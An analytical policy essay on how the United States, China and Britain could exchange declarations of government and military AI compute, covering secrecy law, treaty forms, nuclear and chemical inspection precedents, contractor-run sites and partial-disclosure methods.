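The simplest trade is equal obligations, where both governments declare the same things above the same threshold on the same date. Legislators can understand this, and neither side has to admit to being weaker. But equal rules can have very unequal effects, as the site lists of A and B show. B might demand something extra in return, or insist that declarations give only totals.

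The two sides could aim for equal information instead. Suppose B already knows A's total to within 10 percent from company accounts, while A knows B's only to within a factor of three. Equal precision would require B to declare its total and A to declare nothing, which B would surely refuse. A could offer in return something B doesn't know, such as the size of its government's classified holdings. This is the most interesting of the trades for state compute, because the leader would give its secret government total in return for the challenger's national total. It would be very hard to negotiate, though, because A would have to admit how little it knows about B's chips, and each side would exaggerate the value of its own disclosures.

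In a phased exchange, each party reveals a little at a time and stops if the other stops. The size of each step is hard to set when holdings are unequal. If A and B each named one government site a year, after three years B would have revealed all three of its sites and A only 7.5 percent of its 40. If each had to reveal the same share of its government chips, B's smallest step would be a third, and A would have to name 13 or 14 sites to match it. Declaring totals first and sites later would only delay this problem for B.

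Finally, the leader could offer access to chips in return for disclosure. China might want this more than any other offer. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The exporter could record each chip's serial number when it is sold and make later shipments depend on regular declarations. The US government already uses chip exports to influence other countries, so it would have the legal tools and the staff.

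The offer would strengthen the rival whose capacity the declarations are supposed to reveal, and some American officials would reject it for that reason alone. The September talks excluded export controls from the start. Washington may also have less to offer over time. Epoch reported in April that Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20 it had been selling there. If such sales go ahead without any duty to declare, China has less reason to accept one later.

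Chip access also seems to be a better incentive for declaring commercial compute than for declaring military compute. The United States would be very unlikely to sell chips to the Chinese armed forces, so it would require the buyer to keep them in civilian data centers. China could then declare every imported chip without declaring the chips its military holds. To get those declared, Washington would have to make civilian sales depend on a military declaration, which would be a much bigger concession for Beijing.

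With the invented figures, if A sold B 200,000 chips a year under such a deal, each year's sales would equal 2 percent of A's holdings and 13 percent of B's. If B stopped declaring after three years, A could stop the shipments, but B would keep the 600,000 chips it had already bought.

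## Domestic law and secrecy rules

If the United States and China agreed to exchange declarations of their government and military AI compute, officials would still need legal authorization to hand them over. In both countries, an official who gives a foreign government the location of a classified data center without authorization commits a crime. Governments can waive their own secrecy rules, but the number of people who must agree varies widely between countries.

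### What American officials may release

Most American secrecy about data centers is based on Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. The order lets officials classify information whose release could damage national security, including the capabilities and weak points of government installations. The official who classified a fact can usually declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor. A president could overrule them or rewrite the order without Congress's approval.

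The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. If a dozen agencies had each published the size of one cluster, a table of all twelve might show which agency's work the government values most, and could therefore be classified. A national declaration is such a table, so agencies that see no harm in their own figures might still object to the combined list.

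The US government can share classified military data with a foreign government without declassifying it or making it public, as it did with the coordinates of its missile bases under START. But the standing rules for such releases suit allies. One test is whether the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does. China would fail that test for a list of American military data centers, so the president would have to make an exception.

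Congress has given intelligence agencies extra secrecy protections. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure, though the director can authorize their release. A chip count could reveal a method. If a CIA cluster tripled in a year, for example, that might suggest the agency had begun analyzing intercepted calls automatically. The NSA has stronger protection under a 1959 law, which provides that no other law requires it to disclose its organization or activities. A law requiring all agencies to report their chips would probably have to override the 1959 law by name to cover the NSA.

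Congress has already required a disclosure similar to an aggregate declaration. Under a 2007 law, the Director of National Intelligence publishes the total national intelligence budget each year, but not each agency's share. A single figure for all intelligence compute would reveal about as much.

Nuclear-weapons data is harder to release. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which is secret from its creation without an official having to classify it. A president can't release it just by rewriting the executive order, and sharing it with another government generally takes a special agreement that goes before Congress. These rules would affect checks on what El Capitan has been running, because an auditor would need Restricted Data to repeat part of a weapons simulation. They would hardly affect a count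 of its processors, because the government has already described the machine in public.

### Treaty, executive agreement or promise

The president would also have to choose a legal form for the declaration.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Can it make companies report? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Usually only with a further law |
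| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each house | Yes, if the same law requires it |
| Executive agreement | The president | Only as far as existing law allows |
| Non-binding arrangement | The president or an agency | Only as far as existing law allows |

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to get because 34 senators can block it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 and New START by 71 to 26, but it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Senate approval also doesn't make a treaty permanent. Presidents have withdrawn from several arms-control treaties without a Senate vote.

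The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, bars the president from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation. An agreement that only required the United States to declare its compute would not impose such a limit, so an executive agreement would probably be enough. A cap on the Pentagon's training runs would probably require a treaty or legislation, although a government lawyer could argue that a data center is not an armament.

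Existing US law may already let the government require companies to declare their compute. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies and other organizations to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips depending on the numerical precision. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

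A non-binding arrangement is the quickest option, but Congress can still hinder it. Since 2023 the executive branch has had to send Congress significant non-binding arrangements as well as binding ones. Congress can also withhold funds, and since 2011 it has restricted NASA and the White House science office from spending on bilateral work with China. A similar restriction could stop officials from preparing a list of data centers for the Chinese government.

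### The exclusion in the nuclear safeguards agreement

The United States has already promised to declare sensitive facilities to an international body while keeping the right to leave some out. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that, under the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors would visit their reactors but not American ones, which might slow their companies down and expose trade secrets. President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open every American nuclear activity to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, according to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

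The agreement that carried out Johnson's offer took effect in 1980. The United States alone decided which facilities to list, and it could remove any that became associated with national-security work. It listed more than 200. The IAEA first chose three for full inspection, two reactors and a fuel plant, partly because inspecting everything the Americans and British offered would have doubled its safeguards budget.

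After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA wrote a model Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and gives inspectors more access. The United States accepted the whole text but added an exclusion in Article 1.b, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reproduces. The United States applies the protocol except where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to locations or information associated with them.

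The word "associated" makes the exclusion very broad, and the United States decides what it covers. Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, told senators that the country could invoke it "unilaterally and without explanation", but assured them that it was "not a national inconvenience exemption" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004). Each affected department decides for itself when to use the exclusion, according to the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

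In 2006, Congress turned this discretion into a prohibition. The law, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, forbids the government to declare any Defense or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance" or to let the IAEA inspect one. It also bars the government from giving the IAEA classified information. A president who wanted to declare such a site under the protocol would need Congress to change the law.

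Agencies use the exclusion by leaving a site off the list, and no public count of the excluded sites seems to exist, so it is hard to say how often they have used it. In 2002 the American ambassador told the IAEA that his government would make "full and repeated use" of its rights to exclude activities and restrict access. The Defense Department expected to rely on the exclusion almost everywhere, and to consider restricted visits only at Energy Department sites where it had interests.

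The accidental publication of the first American declaration provides the best evidence of how the exclusion works. In May 2009 President Obama sent Congress the draft, as the law required, and the Government Printing Office published it by mistake, then took it down. The Washington Times (2009) described a 268-page document with the addresses of hundreds of sites, and quoted Senator Christopher Bond calling it "a virtual treasure map". Government auditors later reported officials' view that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. Four agencies, including the Defense Department, had screened the list beforehand to keep out anything of direct security significance, according to *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. The leak did little harm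 largely because the most sensitive sites were not on the list.

The national security exclusion suited the purpose of the US Additional Protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons, so other countries expected it to have undeclared nuclear activities, and the IAEA was not trying to find them. The United States joined the protocol to show other countries that inspections would not put their companies at a disadvantage. A compute agreement would need to reassure China about the American government's computers, which a similar exclusion would leave out.

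Suppose the invented states A and B from the discussion of unequal holdings both copied the exclusion. A could leave out the 700,000 chips that its government owns or reserves, which are 7 percent of its total. B could leave out 350,000, or 23 percent. At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, B could link these chips together and perform 10^24 operations in about 48 minutes. The word "associated" might also let B leave out a commercial data center where its army rented a few racks. If the agreement also copied the right to remove facilities, B could declare a cluster for a year, then remove it from the list and have a forbidden model the next day.

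Exempting secret sites from inspection but still counting their chips would do less damage. This would require a clause that protects locations and activities but not the number of chips, whereas Article 1.b protects all information associated with those locations and activities.

The protocol also shows that an agreement can take effect slowly even when it leaves out everything secret and nobody on the Senate committee opposes it. The United States signed it in June 1998, and the Senate received it in May 2002. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 19 to 0 in March 2004. Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after it was signed.

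### The president's power to refuse an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause like Article 1.b, but in 1998 Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national-security interests. When the Senate debated the convention in 1997, opponents led by Jesse Helms argued that foreign inspectors would spy on American companies and search them unconstitutionally. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval.

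The IAEA agreed to the nuclear exclusion, so the United States can lawfully use it to leave a site off its list. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention never agreed to a power of refusal. A president who used the power granted by American law to block a challenge inspection would still break the convention, because a country can't use its own statute as an excuse for violating a treaty.

No president is publicly known to have used the power. A president would be most likely to use it in response to a challenge inspection, and no government had requested one through July 2025. Arms-control specialists have still criticized the power, pointing out that other governments could adopt the same law and cite the American example.

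If every party to a compute agreement let its head of government refuse inspections, the declarations could look complete while the most important entries went unchecked. A state with 15,000 chips at an intelligence site could list 10,000 and refuse every visit. This would still be less harmful than copying the nuclear exclusion. The site would be on the register, the head of government would have to refuse openly, and the other parties could treat the refusal as a breach. Under an exclusion like Article 1.b, they might never know that the site existed.

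A compute agreement could make this power harder to abuse by requiring each party to pass its implementing law before the agreement took effect, so that the other parties could read the law first. The agreement could also limit refusals, for example by allowing a short delay in an emergency but no permanent veto.

### China and Britain

China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective May 1. The law covers secrets about defense, science, technology and the economy, so officials could apply it to a commercial cluster as well as a military one. The revision added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. It also requires agencies to protect data that becomes secret when combined, much like the American rule on compilations.

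Chinese law allows officials to give state secrets to foreigners with the proper approval. If the Communist Party's leaders decided to declare military compute, they would probably face fewer legal obstacles than an American president would. The legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties and is very unlikely to reject one the leaders want.

The same law would make a Chinese declaration harder to verify. A procurement officer or engineer who told inspectors about a missing data center could go to prison for leaking a secret, and the "work secrets" category gives officials a reason to withhold even routine records about power and equipment. American law punishes such leaks too, so an agreement that relied on whistleblowers would need both countries to protect them. But American reporters, legislators and courts can question what their government has declared, and China has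 no equally independent check on its government.

Few people in Britain would have to consent to a declaration, which makes it closer to China than to the United States. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to disclose certain defense and intelligence information "without lawful authority", but the government can give that authority. The government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, but neither house has to approve it. Parliament would need to pass a law only if the treaty required a change to domestic law, such as letting inspectors into private buildings, which Parliament allowed for chemical weapons in 1996.

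Britain's main difficulty is that some of its secrets come from the United States, so its declarations could depend on American secrecy rules. The two countries share nuclear-weapons information under a 1958 agreement and exchange intelligence closely. If a British cluster processed American intercepts, the British government would probably want American consent before describing the cluster to anyone else.

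### Sites that companies run

Companies operate many of the US government's most sensitive computers. A contractor runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which houses the El Capitan supercomputer, and Amazon runs cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret work. The government could declare a contractor's chips from its own records, but inspectors would have to enter buildings where private firms have rights.

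The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires inspectors to get an owner's consent or a warrant before they enter the private parts of a business, and a treaty can't override it. The law on nuclear inspections therefore provides for warrants. The US Code's *Procedures for complementary access* also denies inspectors access to pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the inspection protocol requires it. The Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* doesn't allow staff from the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies to join a visit to a private site, presumably so that owners don't fear being fined for unrelated violations.

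Most of this would work for a compute agreement that only counted chips. An agreement that also limited training would have to change the list of protected data, because the list covers research data, which includes training logs. Otherwise a company could let inspectors into the server hall but lawfully refuse to show them those logs.

American courts treat trade secrets as property, so the government might owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment if it exposed one. The 1998 chemical-weapons act deals with this by letting companies seek damages from the United States if international inspectors leak their secrets. A chip count is probably worth less than a chemical formula, but a cloud company could still lose business if a rival learned how much spare capacity it had.

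Cloud contracts can also restrict what a company may declare. Defense contracts commonly forbid a supplier to release information about the work without the department's permission. The department can give that permission, but it can't waive the supplier's promises to other customers. In the earlier example of a building with 20,000 chips, the defense ministry could allow the company to declare the 5,000 that the ministry reserves. The customers using the other 15,000 might have contracts that keep even their names secret, so a law would have to override those clauses.

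### The 2026 data center bill

A pending US Senate bill would override clauses of this kind, but mainly for private data centers. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. Data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, enough for almost 18,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, would have to report their water use, electricity use and backup power every year. The government would publish the reports, and nondisclosure agreements could not block them. An operator that knowingly failed to report could be fined up to $100,000 a day.

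The bill exempts every "dedicated Federal data center", which it defines as one owned and operated exclusively by or for the federal government, including the intelligence agencies. The words "by or for" probably extend the exemption to Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions. A site that serves both the government and private customers, as the one at Fort Bliss might, would report only what the White House budget office required. A private data center that shares a building with a dedicated federal one would have to report in full.

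The budget office would have 180 days to set standards for compiling similar information about federal and shared data centers and sending it to the relevant committees of Congress. It would have to consult the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies, and could make any exemptions that national security required. Officials could publish some of the results.

This inventory may be the most useful part of the bill for a future declaration. A government has to count its own data centers before it can declare them, and agencies that had already debated which facts were too sensitive for Congress would find it easier to decide what to tell another country. But the inventory would cover power and water, not the number or type of chips.

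The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The law firm King & Spalding judged in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (July 2026) that Warner's proposals probably wouldn't pass in their current form before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Another bill in his package would require companies to give the NSA access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. Together, the two bills would have companies disclose far more to the government than the government discloses about itself.

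### Ways to declare without exposing everything

The most familiar remedy is a confidential annex, which would keep site lists from the public as START did. An annex protects the lists only as well as the least careful office that handles them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the IAEA labeled the 2009 nuclear list "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", whereas the United States considered it "Sensitive but Unclassified". The list leaked through the American government's own printing office. An annex on compute should therefore specify how each government must store the lists and how its legislature may read them.

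A more cautious method is to show documents without handing them over. Under the 1977 text of the safeguards agreement, the United States can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on American premises. A compute agreement could let foreign officials read a register in a guarded room in Washington and leave without a copy. This would protect a list of 60,000 serial numbers fairly well, but officials could memorize a short list, such as three addresses.

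Using cleared inspectors would make visits less risky, but no single government's clearance would satisfy both sides. American clearances normally go only to American citizens, and China probably wouldn't accept an American's word that a Pentagon data center was following the rules. An international body could hire inspectors whom both governments had vetted. Under the nuclear protocol, the United States has three months to reject an inspector before they get access. A rule like that can keep out a suspected spy, but a government could also use it to reject competent inspectors. Vetted inspectors would still remember what they saw, so a government would still want managed access.

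A president could avoid arguments over each site by declassifying a few kinds of facts before talks began. For every government cluster above an agreed size, these could include the chip model, the quantity and the power supply, while locations and uses stayed secret. The United States did something similar in 2010, when it disclosed that its stockpile held 5,113 nuclear warheads at the end of September 2009. The Energy and Defense Departments both had to approve the release because the Atomic Energy Act covered the figure. The first Trump administration later declined to release newer totals, and the Biden administration resumed disclosure in 2021. A president can therefore stop the updates, but rivals will still have the figures already published.

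Governments could also keep AI clusters away from their most sensitive military sites. If the invented state's 15,000 chips were inside an intelligence headquarters, inspectors who came to count them would pass its guards, antennas and staff. If the state moved the chips to a plain building 30 kilometers away and linked the two sites with an encrypted line, inspectors could stay away from the headquarters while making the physical checks that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes. Officials would also have a weaker legal case for calling a stand-alone server hall a security site, and inspectors would have less reason to ask to go anywhere else.

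A government can most easily locate a cluster outside a military base before building it. To move an existing cluster, the hypothetical state would need about 21 megawatts at the new building, and the power connection alone could take years. Its generals might also object, correctly, that a building outside the base would be easier to attack. Some computers, such as those on a warship, have to stay where they are. The US Army plans to put data centers on its bases, where they will be harder to declare later than data centers just outside.
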